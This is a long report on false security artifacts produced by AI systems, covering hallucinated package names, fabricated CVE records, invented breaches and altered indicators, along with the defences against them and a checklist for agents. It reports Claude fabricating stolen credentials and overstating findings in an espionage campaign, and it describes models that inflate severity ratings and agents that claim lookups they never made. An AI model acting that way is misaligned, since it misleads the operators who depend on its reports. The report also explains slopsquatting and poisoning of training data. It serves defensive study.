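Project Glasswing provides evidence from beyond curl. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to let companies and open-source projects search for flaws with Mythos, and lists some of the findings in a public ledger. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), as of November 2 Anthropic had marked 217 findings as fixed and had reported 4,866 more to maintainers. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

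The 217 fixes are the strongest evidence, because in each case somebody judged the problem worth correcting. The 4,866 reports may not all describe genuine flaws. Poireault notes that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

The ledger's count of fixes is probably also too low. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

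VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, considers the results a failure. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the ledger but only 15 fixes. The gap may be due as much to maintainers' lack of time as to the quality of the findings. VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings reviewed were real, given that curl had rejected 19 of the first 34 it published from OSS Scanner.

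The two figures measure different things. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the 94.2% is the share of findings that outside security firms confirmed as real, including duplicates and those a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic also counts real bugs that fall outside a project's threat model, meaning the kinds of attack the project sets out to resist. Curl's batch scored 91% on a similarly broad definition, but 11% on curl's own definition of a vulnerability.

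Models also tend to overstate severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A project that trusted Claude's ratings would interrupt other work for many flaws its own developers would have left for later.

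### Invented breaches

Companies can also receive false reports of breaches in their systems. CyberScoop's *Ghost breaches*, an April 2026 article by Mary Catherine Sullivan and Brett Callow, describes three incidents. Sullivan and Callow work at FTI Consulting, which advises companies on crisis communication and so has an interest in the subject.

In the first incident, a language model wrote a detailed story about a data breach that never happened. A reporter at a reputable outlet picked it up and asked the company for comment. Within hours, the company had mobilised its communications staff and was drafting statements.

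The second incident began with a real breach from years earlier. A news site redesigned its pages, which gave old articles new addresses and dates. AI news aggregators then presented the breach as a developing story, and the company had to answer questions about it again. Because the breach was real, finding the error required checking its date, not just confirming that it happened.

In the third, a security publication quoted a well-known researcher on an email fraud that had supposedly cost a British company nearly a billion pounds. The researcher had never spoken to the publication, and AI had made up the quotations.

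The article's summary refers to three full-scale crisis responses, but the text describes only one, in the first case. That description mentions work on public statements but not, for example, staff disconnecting computers. The authors withheld the companies' names to avoid causing harm. CyberScoop confirmed the incidents with the authors, which is weaker than confirmation from the companies. The false SQLite records are better evidence of a technical response, since the tickets and advisories are public.

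Sullivan and Callow also warn that threat intelligence feeds might absorb a false story, and that security software might then isolate systems automatically. Business partners might cut their connections to the supposed victim, and criminals might mention the "known incident" in phishing emails to make them more convincing. These consequences are plausible, particularly where software acts on a feed without human review, but the article gives no examples of them.

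### Attackers receive false results too

Invented findings can also mislead the people carrying out an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

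Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic concluded that the attackers had to check every claimed result carefully, and that this need for checking remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic doesn't say how many of the claims were false, so the error rate is unknown. The company could see directly how the group used Claude, but outsiders can't check its account. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models. Anthropic's admission that Claude fabricated results is easier to believe than the rest of its account, since it makes Claude look less capable.

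An attacker soon discovers that a supposedly stolen password is fake, because the login fails. But a company that hires testers to attack its systems may have only their written report. If the testers let a model write the report and don't repeat the steps it describes, the company could spend days changing passwords that nobody had obtained.

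## How well technical checks work

A failed login immediately reveals a fabricated password, and checking whether a package exists does much the same for a fabricated package name. The existence check is easy to run and involves no guesswork, but it can't catch a fabricated name that an attacker has already registered.

### What an existence check misses

Raj and Sahu measured this gap in a coding assistant they built around Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They wrote 300 Python requests by hand, 105 of them adversarial. Their program extracted the package names from each answer and looked them up on PyPI. It then tested the registered packages using their registry metadata, such as maintainers and project pages.

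In 385 runs, including 85 by a larger fallback model, the program flagged 179 of 823 package mentions. PyPI had no package for 89 of the flagged mentions but had one for the other 90, so an existence check alone would have missed those 90.

That half probably includes many false alarms, because import names can differ from package names. For example, "import cv2" loads the image-processing package opencv-python, so looking up "cv2" finds nothing even though the code is correct. Raj and Sahu's program therefore has a list of 24 such pairs, which it uses only after a lookup has failed. If it used the list first, an attacker could register a malicious package as cv2, and the program would check opencv-python instead and miss it.

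This order can cause correct imports to be flagged, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. The correct way to load the image package Pillow is "import PIL", but PyPI also has a long-abandoned package called pil, so the lookup succeeds, the program never checks its list, and the metadata test flags the old package. The name pil accounts for 36 of the 90 registered mentions. Another 18 are faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage, which are also the correct import names of well-known packages.

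Raj and Sahu don't report how many of these 54 mentions came from import statements and how many from install commands. If all 54 were correct imports, registered names would make up 36 of the remaining 125 flags, or 29%. Either figure is too high for anyone to rely on an existence check alone.

In an install command, the same names would fetch the wrong software. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, looked up four of them on PyPI on September 2. Someone who wants to extract tables from PDFs needs tabula-py, but "pip install tabula" fetches an unrelated program for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012. The PyPI package haystack is a tool for searching a program's memory, while the AI framework of that name is listed as haystack-ai. These packages are years old, so nobody registered them to exploit language models, but they would still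 pass an existence check when the user wanted different software.

Schipper also checked the 34 different package names that coding agents had proposed installing on his computer in August. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was his own unpublished tool. An early version of his script had mistaken the ordinary words "installation", "both" and "binaries" for package names, and all three were registered. One developer's records can't give an error rate, but they show that a lookup can reject a valid tool and approve words that nobody meant as package names.

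Reading the names correctly made a large difference in Raj and Sahu's tests. Their first version searched the whole answer, including the prose, so it flagged words such as "github" and "python", and it gave up on 55 of 70 requests (79%). Restricting the search to code lowered this share to 57%, and adding the list of import names lowered it to 30%. The exact gains are uncertain because the sets of requests overlapped only partly.

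### Judging a package by its metadata

For registered packages, Raj and Sahu used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into groups. Eight of its ten features came from the package's name, such as its length and whether it contained words like "magic" or "helper". The other two, the number of maintainers and whether the package had a GitHub link, came from the metadata and carried 82% of the weight in the classifier's decisions.

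The researchers therefore tried replacing the classifier, which combined 400 decision trees, with a rule that fits in one line: flag a package only if it has neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link. They compared the two by F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The rule averaged 0.99 and the classifier 0.98. A stricter rule, which accepted a package only if it had both, averaged 0.55 because it also flagged genuine packages that lacked one of them.

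The near-perfect scores are based on only 2 to 12 invented names in the test set for each model. For two of the seven models, the 95% confidence interval covered the whole possible range, from 0 to 1. The result shows that the complicated classifier added nothing measurable, but not that either method would work this well in practice.

The maintainer count may not be available. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that PyPI's public interface shows maintainers only to a project's administrators, so the count is zero for most projects. With counts from PyPI, the one-line rule would flag almost every package without a GitHub link, including genuine ones.

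A flagged package also isn't necessarily malicious. One flagged name, taskgraph, belongs to a Mozilla project, and Raj and Sahu did not check which of the suspicious packages were harmful. They warn that the classifier would treat genuine new packages as suspicious for months. They also did not test whether an attacker could evade it by adding a GitHub link and a convincing description.

### Scores instead of a yes or no

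In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) give each suspicious package a probability instead of just flagging it. A company could then, for example, block packages that score above 0.9 and send those above 0.2 to a person for review.

Each rule starts with a score that treats the researchers' prior judgement as if it were a record of past alarms. The rule for recently registered packages with no named author starts with 3 correct alarms and 7 false ones, which gives a score of 3/10, or 0.30. If reviewers later confirm s alarms and reject f, the score becomes:

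(3 + s) / (10 + s + f)

One false alarm would lower it to 3/11, or about 0.27, and 20 would lower it to 3/30, or 0.10. (The paper gives 0.13 for the last case, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

A name missing from PyPI starts with a score of 0.98, because a failed lookup is strong evidence. That score is weighted as if it came from 100 past alarms, so a few contrary cases barely change it. A recently registered package with only one release starts at 0.40. If several rules apply to a package, the program uses the highest score. It doesn't multiply the scores, because several rules respond to the same recent registration and so aren't independent.

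The researchers tested the method on 1,734 Python programs written by six models. Of these, 1,134 were for tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark built around common libraries. None of them contained an invented import once cv2 and dateutil were matched to their packages. This is consistent with Churilov's rates of 3.6 to 5.0%, because models are unlikely to invent imports when a task calls for a familiar library. The other 600 programs were written in response to requests for obscure or nonexistent libraries, and 244 of them contained an import that did not exist.

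The metadata rules added ten flags, all for two registered packages, pyzenith and chartcraft, at a score of 0.30. The researchers stress that they aren't accusing either project of wrongdoing. The requests had named both packages, so the models did not invent them.

The scores were well calibrated on average, with an error of 0.016 without the metadata rules and 0.029 with them. But these figures are little evidence about the metadata scores, because 225 of the 235 flags came from failed lookups and the researchers used the same registry to decide which flags were correct. They treated every registered package as genuine, so they counted all ten metadata flags as false alarms. A proper test of the metadata scores would need registered packages that investigators had already identified as harmless or malicious.

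Hillah and colleagues also searched the OSV database and found no malware entry for either package. Such an entry can give much firmer grounds for blocking a package, but it exists only after someone has discovered and reported the malware.

### Letting a model write only registered names

Software can stop a model from writing an unregistered name, rather than checking the name afterwards. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this in four steps.

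1. Before anyone uses the model, the program turns a list of 706,618 PyPI names into a map of all their possible spellings, letter by letter.
2. While the model writes, the program watches the text. It does nothing during ordinary prose or code, and steps in only when the model writes "pip install" in a block of code.
3. A language model writes in short pieces of text and gives every possible next piece a score. The program checks whether adding each piece would still leave the beginning of at least one registered name. If not, it sets that piece's score to minus infinity.
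4. The program allows a space or a new line only when the letters so far form a complete registered name. It then repeats the process for any further packages in the command.

If ℓ(v) is the model's score for piece v, the probability that it writes an allowed piece is:

P(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / sum of exp(ℓ(u)) over all allowed pieces u

A forbidden piece has a probability of exactly zero, however strongly the model would otherwise have preferred it.

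Liu and colleagues compared PackMonitor with two simpler defences on five small models from 2023 and 2024. Retrieval added the names of real packages to the request, and self-checking prompted the model to review and correct its answer. Another model wrote 1,000 coding tasks for each test, adapting them to provoke invented names. The table gives the percentage of recommended packages that did not exist. Its last column shows how long an answer took with PackMonitor relative to the unprotected model.

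| Model | No defence | Retrieval | Self-check | Both | PackMonitor | Time with PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39 | 5.77 | 7.55 | 6.17 | 0 | 1.13× |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27 | 5.94 | 3.98 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.24× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25 | 3.33 | 1.95 | 2.54 | 0 | 1.07× |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93 | 4.79 | 3.93 | 4.34 | 0 | 1.28× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71 | 5.15 | 4.22 | 4.76 | 0 | 1.08× |

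Retrieval helped little because a model can ignore the names it receives. The combined defence seems to have worked well for CodeLlama, but the model also recommended only 231 packages instead of 1,004. Search worked much better in the tests by Spira and colleagues, where the agent was looking for one particular project and could copy its address from the results.

PackMonitor added between 0.06 and 0.6 seconds to the average answer. Building the map takes about 4.4 seconds, but the program does this only once and then reloads the map in less than a tenth of a second. PackMonitor did not change the models' scores on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. This is unsurprising, since the problems ask for short functions, which rarely require an install command.

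The zeros follow from the design, because any name on PyPI's list counts as correct, so they don't show that the model recommended the right package. In the paper's example, a model asked to install Protocol Buffers suggests google-protobuf, which does not exist, instead of the real package, protobuf. Once the model has written "google-", PackMonitor lets it continue only with registered names that begin that way, which rules out protobuf. The model could therefore recommend an unrelated Google package, which would install without the error that an invented name would cause. Liu and colleagues don't measure how often such substitutions happen.

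For the same reason, PackMonitor can't block invented names that attackers have registered. Once a name is registered, the next update of the list makes it an allowed answer. Updating the list less often would delay this, but it would also keep the model from recommending genuine new packages. PackMonitor can use a custom list, so a company could limit the model to packages its staff have approved. That would keep out attackers' names, but also any genuine packages the staff hadn't approved.

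PackMonitor also covers only install commands in a chat. Liu and colleagues did not test it on agents or on files that list a project's dependencies. PackMonitor needs access to the model's scores while the model is writing, so the company running the model would have to install it. A customer who receives only the finished text could not.

### Retraining and its weak point

Retraining a model reduces the number of names it invents without requiring a check on every answer, but it can damage the model's other abilities. Liu and colleagues examined the models that Spracklen's team had retrained for its 2024 study and found that DeepSeek-Coder still invented 2.66% of packages and CodeLlama 10.27%. DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score had dropped from 72.6% to 45.7%, and CodeLlama's from 18.3% to 4.3%.

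Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, try to avoid this damage with a method they call adaptive unlearning. The model answers programming requests, and a program compares the packages it names with a copy of PyPI's list. The program sorts the text into real package names, invented ones and everything else, and training treats each group differently:

total loss = 1.00 × L(real names) + 1.25 × L(invented names) + 1.00 × L(everything else)

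Training adjusts the model to minimize this total. The first term shrinks when the model becomes more likely to write the real names. The second shrinks when the model becomes less likely than the original model to write the invented ones. The third keeps the rest of its writing stable, and in an early version without it, the model's coding got much worse.

When a request no longer produces invented names, or the model has trained on it for five rounds, the model rewords the request and training continues. Six rounds of rewording lowered the rate of invented names to 3.9%, compared with 10.7% without rewording. Further rounds raised the rate again.

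The researchers tested two DeepSeek models on Python requests chosen because they produced many invented names. The table also includes gradient ascent, an older method that trains the model not to produce the invented names.

| Model and method | Invented packages (%) | Average coding score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, unchanged | 21.23 | 66.98 |
| 7B, gradient ascent | 7.20 | 66.95 |
| 7B, adaptive unlearning | 2.56 | 68.57 |
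| 16B, unchanged | 27.75 | 77.40 |
| 16B, gradient ascent | 13.75 | 77.35 |
| 16B, adaptive unlearning | 6.13 | 73.17 |

Adaptive unlearning clearly reduced the errors most. For the larger model, however, gradient ascent removed about half of the errors with almost no loss in coding performance, while adaptive unlearning lowered that performance by 4.2 points. The 40 test requests were rewordings of the 20 that the researchers had used for training, so the results show that the improvement holds when requests are reworded, but not that it extends to new programming tasks.

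The training signal rewards names that exist, whether or not they suit the task. In one of the paper's examples, the model at first responds to a request for a web framework by inventing the packages wsgi and asgi. After training, it prefers uvicorn and wsgiref. Uvicorn is a sensible choice, but wsgiref comes with Python and doesn't need to be installed.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by registering an invented name before the retraining starts. The program then finds the name on PyPI and classifies it as real, so training makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package. Nothing in the process would reveal the mistake. Spracklen and colleagues call this attack "oracle poisoning" and advise developers to audit the list first.

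The damage would also be harder to undo than with PackMonitor, which blocks a claimed name as soon as the name is removed from its list. A retrained model would have learned to prefer the name and would need further training. Developers could exclude names that attackers registered after seeing the model's answers by using a copy of PyPI from before the model's release. But the program would then class genuine newer packages as invented, and training would discourage the model from recommending them.

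### Asking a model to check the answer

A second model is easy to add and needs no list, but it may share the first one's mistakes. When the detector flagged an answer from Llama 3.1 8B, Raj and Sahu had the model try again at a higher temperature. This fixed 28 of 114 cases. They then sent 85 of the remaining 86 requests to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and the detector flagged its answers to 71 of them (84%).

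The two models share much of their training, and both invented names such as pdfgenius and vectorcache. But the 84% may overstate how often the larger model was wrong, because the same detector judged both. If the detector had wrongly flagged the first answer only for a correct "import PIL", the larger model could write the same line and be wrongly flagged too.

Raj and Sahu recommend a fallback model from a different company, though they haven't tested one. It would probably help, but the five models Churilov tested came from four companies and still had 104 invented names in common.

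The evidence on whether models can spot fake CVE IDs is mixed. ChatGPT spotted none of the 100 fake IDs in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*. Asking it to write an advisory and then name the CVE ID would not expose the fakes either, because it almost never recovered even genuine IDs. Claude, however, spotted many of the false SQLite records.

### Fetching the official CVE record

A program can get a vulnerability's details by requesting its record from the CVE list or the NVD, instead of relying on the model's recall. If no record comes back, the CVE number may be invented, or its record may not be public yet. If a record comes back, the program can copy the score and affected versions directly, and the model only has to explain them.

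Retrieval fails if the search returns the wrong record. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) tested models on 500 CVEs, each time with information about a different vulnerability from the one in the question. The models often based their answers on that information. A conventional program can prevent this by comparing the CVE ID in the record with the one in the question before either reaches the model.

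Descriptions are harder to check, because two correct ones can use different words. *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions* (2025) gives the example of CVE-2012-0045, a flaw in the virtual-machine software KVM. The CVE record gives the cause as the handling of "the 0f05 opcode", while China's national database refers to syscall instructions. Both terms mean the same processor instruction, but a program that required identical wording would reject one of the descriptions.

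In the same paper, researchers trained models with rules that reward agreement with known facts, then compared the models' descriptions of 100 CVEs with official records. Every model fabricated fewer details after this training than with ordinary prompting. The researchers counted a detail as fabricated if any part of it was false.

Checking an official record does not help when the record is false. A model that accurately retrieved the record for CVE-2026-51302 in July would have described a critical flaw that SQLite did not have.

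### Copying indicators without a model

A conventional program can search a report for strings that have the form of a hash, address or domain and copy them exactly.

The difficulty is that most matches have nothing to do with an attack. Vasan and colleagues ran two sets of patterns on the same sandbox reports they gave to the language models. Both sets found all 1,472 malicious indicators, but the broader one also returned 15,019 harmless items:

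precision = 1,472 / (1,472 + 15,019) ≈ 0.09

The narrower set of patterns returned 2,115 harmless items, for a precision of 0.41, so analysts relying on patterns alone would have to sort through many false alarms. The models were far more selective but found only 25 to 31% of the indicators, too few to rely on models alone.

Some systems combine pattern matching with a language model. LANCE, described in *Revealing the True Indicators* (2025), first uses patterns to collect every possible indicator. A language model then reads the surrounding text and labels each one as an indicator of compromise or not. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) describes a similar tool that lets an agent request a pattern search for addresses, hashes or CVE IDs instead of writing them itself.

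If the final list comes from the pattern search rather than the model's reply, the model can't alter a hash. It can still mislabel one, as with the Git commit ID that a model listed as a malicious file.

Pattern matching fails when attackers hide an indicator inside a script, because it doesn't appear in readable form. On the scripts in *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), the best pattern tool had an F1 score of 22.4 out of 100, while the two best language models reached about 65. Some open models found no more indicators than the pattern tools did. Language models are therefore useful for decoding such scripts, but even the best make many errors.

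When a model does write out indicators, a program can check each one against the source text. It first puts both into the same form, because analysts often write "hxxp" for "http" and "[.]" for a dot to prevent accidental clicks. It then looks for two kinds of difference:

- A value in the output but not in the source is an invention or an altered copy.
- A value in the source but not in the output is an omission, if the task was to copy the whole list.

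Exact matching against the source would catch a change to a single character of a hash, which a format check would miss. None of the studies discussed here tests exact matching as a defence, so its error rate in practice is unknown. It can't distinguish an attacker's address from a victim's if both appear in the report. It would also reject an address that a model had correctly decoded from a script, since the readable address isn't in the source. A conventional program would then have to repeat the decoding and compare the results.

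Outside databases can add a further check, but Microsoft's agent, which consults VirusTotal, raised precision only slightly in the test by Chen and colleagues. For attack techniques, the best precision rose from 0.35 to 0.42. Each model also processed 24 to 36% more text inside the agent, which adds to the cost. A catalogue can confirm that a technique's number matches its name, but not that the attackers used the technique.

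The table shows which kinds of error each defence can catch. Most entries are based on how the defence works, because few of the trials covered more than one kind of error.

| Defence | Invented identifier | Wrong identifier | Altered copy | False record | Claimed name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence check | Yes | No | If the changed form is unregistered | No | No |
| Metadata check on registered packages | Not applicable | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | If the package looks new or neglected |
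| Malware database | No | If it is known malware | If it matches known malware | No | After somebody reports it |
| Restricting a model to registered names | Yes | No, and may cause it | If the changed form is unregistered | No | No |
| Retraining | Reduces it | No | No | No | No, and may reinforce it |
| Asking a model to check | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not tested | Sometimes | Not tested |
| Fetching the official CVE record | Yes | If the record is compared with the claim | If the record is compared with the claim | No | Not applicable |
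| Pattern extraction with labels from a model | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| Exact matching against the source | Unless the source contains it | No | Yes | No | No |

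## What an agent should verify before it acts

No single defence catches every kind of error, so an agent has to combine several. Three questions cover all the errors described so far:

1. Does the identifier exist?
2. Is it the thing the writer meant?
3. Is what the text says about it true?

An existence check answers the first question, an identity check the second, and a content check the third. The identity check compares the registered entry with what the writer meant, for example by confirming that a CVE record concerns the same product as the report that cites it.

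The identity check is meant to catch wrong identifiers, claimed names and any altered copy that matches a real entry, because all of these pass an existence check. A false record can pass both checks, so only a content check exposes it.

The agent also needs to be able to answer "unresolved", for example when a CVE number has no public record. If it can only answer yes or no, it has to guess in such cases.

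None of the trials discussed so far tested these questions as a complete routine. Trials support some of the individual steps, and the others are based on judgement.

### Sources and checks for each artifact

| Artifact | Does it exist? | Is it the thing meant? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Look up the exact name in the registry that the install command uses | Compare it with the install instructions on the project's own site | Search a malware database, then read the code or run it on an isolated machine |
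| CVE record | Look up the number on cve.org and read its status | Compare the product, version and type of flaw with the report | Check the supplier's security page, open the cited code in the cited version and run the test case |
| Advisory | Find it on the site of the organisation that supposedly issued it | Compare its CVE ID, product and versions with the report | Test the flaw as for a CVE record, and compare the code before and after the supposed fix |
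| Domain | Look it up in the registry for its ending | Compare it with the organisation's published address or, for an indicator, with the original threat report | Look for dated records of attacks that used it |
| IP address | Ask the regional internet registry who holds the block | Compare it with the original threat report | Check when attackers used it and who uses it now |
| File hash | Search malware databases, since no complete register exists | Compare it with the original threat report | Analyse the file |

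To check a package's identity, an agent should start from the project's own install instructions. Anyone who publishes a package can link it to a famous project's GitHub page, but only the project's maintainers can put a package name in those instructions. The instructions can also be wrong, as the llms.txt files with unregistered names showed, so the agent should check whether they are older than the package they name. If they are, a stranger may have claimed a name that the project never registered.

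The agent should read a CVE record's status before its score. The CVE Program requires an explanation when a CNA rejects a published record or marks it as disputed, and program members must show the disputed status wherever they display the record. Copies elsewhere may lack these warnings. The NVD can also lag, because NIST now reanalyses a changed record only if it learns that the change materially affects the details NIST added.

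Berger lists four warning signs of a fabricated record: the supplier's security page doesn't mention the flaw, the references include no code change, the product data are empty or contradictory, and the cited code does not exist. Only the last directly contradicts the claim. A genuine flaw that the supplier hasn't yet fixed could show the other three, so they justify a closer look but not dismissing the record.

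An agent should also count the independent sources of a claim, not the sites that repeat it. A record on cve.org, a copy in the NVD and an alert from a national agency may all come from one anonymous GitHub page, in which case they count as one piece of evidence.

An agent should check severity separately. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), Erick Galinkin of Nvidia told a forum on AI and vulnerability reports that models often inflate severity when asked for a score. They may do better if they judge each CVSS question on its own against its definition. An agent could answer the questions this way and let a conventional program calculate the score.

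Claims about domains and IP addresses can become outdated. An attacker may abandon a rented server, and the hosting company may give the server's address to somebody else. A report that was accurate in March can lead a company to block an innocent business in June.

### Matching the checks to the action

The agent doesn't need to run every check before every action. The table suggests a minimum for each, based on judgement.

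| Action | What a mistake costs | Minimum before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or summarising | Little, if the agent labels the claim as unverified | No check, but the agent must not follow instructions in the text |
| Opening a ticket | Staff time | Existence and identity checks, with the ticket stating what remains unchecked |
| Installing a package | Possible theft of passwords or control of the machine | All three checks, or a package that staff have already approved |
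| Changing code | A new fault in working software | A content check on the flaw, and a person's review of the change |
| Blocking traffic | Loss of a service people need, or an attacker who gets through | Comparison with the source, a check on who uses the address, and an expiry date |

Some mistakes are easy to reverse, such as a ticket opened in error, which staff can close. But uninstalling a malicious package does not recover a password it has already sent to an attacker. Removing a mistaken firewall rule takes seconds but does not restore the orders a shop lost while the rule blocked its customers. Even a reversible action stays in force until somebody notices the mistake.

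A simple calculation shows why the cost of a mistake should determine the check. Let p be the share of artifacts that are bad, L the loss from acting on a bad one, c the share of bad ones that a check catches, and K the cost of the check, including delay. The check pays for itself when:

p > K / (c × L)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a content check takes half an hour and catches 80% of bad artifacts. If a mistaken ticket wastes one hour, the check is worthwhile only when more than 62.5% of artifacts are bad. If a malicious package causes 200 hours of work, the check is worthwhile when more than about 0.31% (one in 320) are bad. The required share is inversely proportional to the loss.

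A person's approval can replace a content check when the agent can't perform one, but only if the person sees the evidence. Asking only "Install this package?" makes it easy to approve without checking. A better request shows where the name came from, who published the package and when, and what the agent couldn't verify.

An agent that changes code should also confirm that the vulnerable path through the program is gone. Mend.io, which sells tools for checking AI-written code, recommends this in its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. A fix can make one demonstration of an attack fail but leave the flaw open to a slightly different attack. If the vulnerability record is false, no vulnerable path exists, so an agent that looks for one before editing will find nothing and should stop there.

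### An example with three identifiers

Suppose a company's agent receives a machine-written security bulletin warning that attackers are exploiting CVE-1900-20417, a critical flaw in version 2.4 of a program called ExampleLog. The bulletin advises readers to install a package called examplelog-hotfix and delete any file with a given SHA-256 hash. These details are invented for this example, and the CVE number has a prefix reserved for examples, but assume here that the number is ordinary.

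The agent finds the CVE record on cve.org, where it isn't marked as rejected or disputed. The record names ExampleLog 2.4, which the company uses, so it passes the existence and identity checks. The evidence for the flaw is weaker, because the only reference is the reporter's own page and the supplier's site doesn't mention the flaw. The agent finds the cited function in the source code of version 2.4, then runs the test case on an isolated machine. Nothing happens, but the page says the flaw appears only on a type of processor the company doesn't have.

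The agent marks the claim "unresolved". It opens a ticket with the results, asks the supplier about the flaw and proposes limiting which computers can connect to ExampleLog. A person approves the limit for three days. The agent doesn't edit any code.

The package also exists, but somebody registered it six days ago, and the supplier's instructions mention only a package called examplelog. The newly registered package therefore fails the identity check, so the agent refuses to install it and alerts the security staff. The agent doesn't need to find out whether the package is malware or a stranger's well-meant repair, because either way the supplier doesn't offer it.

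To check the hash, the agent follows the bulletin's link to the original threat report. The hash there ends in "7c", while the one in the bulletin ends in "1c", so the bulletin's copy is altered and the agent uses the original. No malware database lists the original hash, so the agent still can't confirm that the file is malicious. It searches the company's computers for the hash anyway, because a search changes nothing on them, and finds no match. It then sets an alert for the hash instead of an automatic deletion, so that a person can examine the file if it appears.

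The next day the supplier confirms the flaw and releases version 2.4.1. The agent checks the new version against the supplier's announcement, and a person approves the upgrade. If the CNA had rejected the record instead, the agent would have closed the ticket and removed the limit on connections. Either way, the agent should log the result and time of each check, because the answer to any of the three questions can change.

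### What official guidance asks for

On May 1, 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes it as these allies' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI* (2026).

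TechInformed reports that the agencies want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. Installing a package from a public registry requires an outgoing connection, so taken literally, the advice would require a person to approve every installation. A company could follow the purpose of the advice by approving the registry once and asking a person only about packages it hasn't used before.

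The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with the system's logs. This would help catch agents that claim to have looked something up when they hadn't.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes slopsquatting as an example attack in *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, though not under that name. It recommends cross-checking a model's output with trusted sources and validating important output automatically, but does not specify a test for package names. A developer could follow this advice by checking only that a package exists, which would not stop the attack.

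According to Mend.io, the newer list from OWASP (2026) based 75% of its ranking on practitioners' votes and 25% on 6,639 recorded incidents. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the votes but near the top in the incident data, so it rose two places. Incident databases contain only what people report, so this doesn't measure how often such errors occur, but it suggests that specialists had underestimated them. Mend.io adds that the project's leaders advise developers to assume that someone will fool the model, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks.

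OWASP (2025) has a separate list for agents, which includes attacks through components that an agent loads while running. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises another entry as agents running unsafe code or commands without proper isolation or review. Following OWASP's lists is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

The CVE Program's rules bind CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), not the companies that use the records. A CNA that isn't the supplier should make a reasonable effort to notify the supplier, but a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, may skip this if it lacks the resources. The current rules took effect on August 25, 2026, after the SQLite case in July. Their list of changes doesn't mention this exemption, so it probably already applied during the case. That weakens the argument that the rules obliged MITRE to contact SQLite's developers.

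MITRE asks people who request a number to say they believe in good faith that the flaw is real and unique. It assesses the evidence "to the extent practical". For the second half of 2026, it planned to collect better data with each request, verify requests from suppliers and add technology to help sort the claims.

The CVE Program's strictest terms are for AI companies that want to assign CVE numbers to flaws their models find. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence and human validation. It also bars companies from assigning a number when the flaw matters only in an unsupported or unrealistic setup, which addresses the invented conditions that Bottle's developer complained about. The pilot initially runs for six months. It covers only participating companies, so its terms would not have applied to the GitHub account behind the SQLite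 records.

NIST's changes in April govern what the NVD adds to records but don't determine what users must verify. ITPro reports that NIST gives priority to flaws that are listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue or that affect software the federal government uses or classes as critical. An agent that waits for the NVD to analyse any other record may wait indefinitely.

### Who should do the checking

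Only the agent's operator, usually the company that uses the agent, knows what it meant to install and what the agent is about to do. Berger and Mend.io both assign much of the verification to the operator. Berger advises companies to distrust new CVEs from unknown sources and to reproduce the flaw where possible. Mend.io argues that neither the model nor its developer should be the final check, because a checker built on the same model shares its blind spots.

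An operator can place an install gate between the agent and the registry. The gate is a conventional program that intercepts each install command and lets through only packages on an allowlist. It can also impose a waiting period on new packages, in the hope that somebody else discovers any malware first. Discovery may be slow, though. PhantomRaven's packages began to collect downloads in August 2025, about two months before Koi reported them. A waiting period also would not stop the agent from installing an old package with the wrong name, such as tabula.

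Registries can protect everyone by reserving the package names that models invent most often, as Spira and colleagues propose. The registries' logs of requests for missing packages would help them choose which names to reserve, but reserving a name also prevents its legitimate use.

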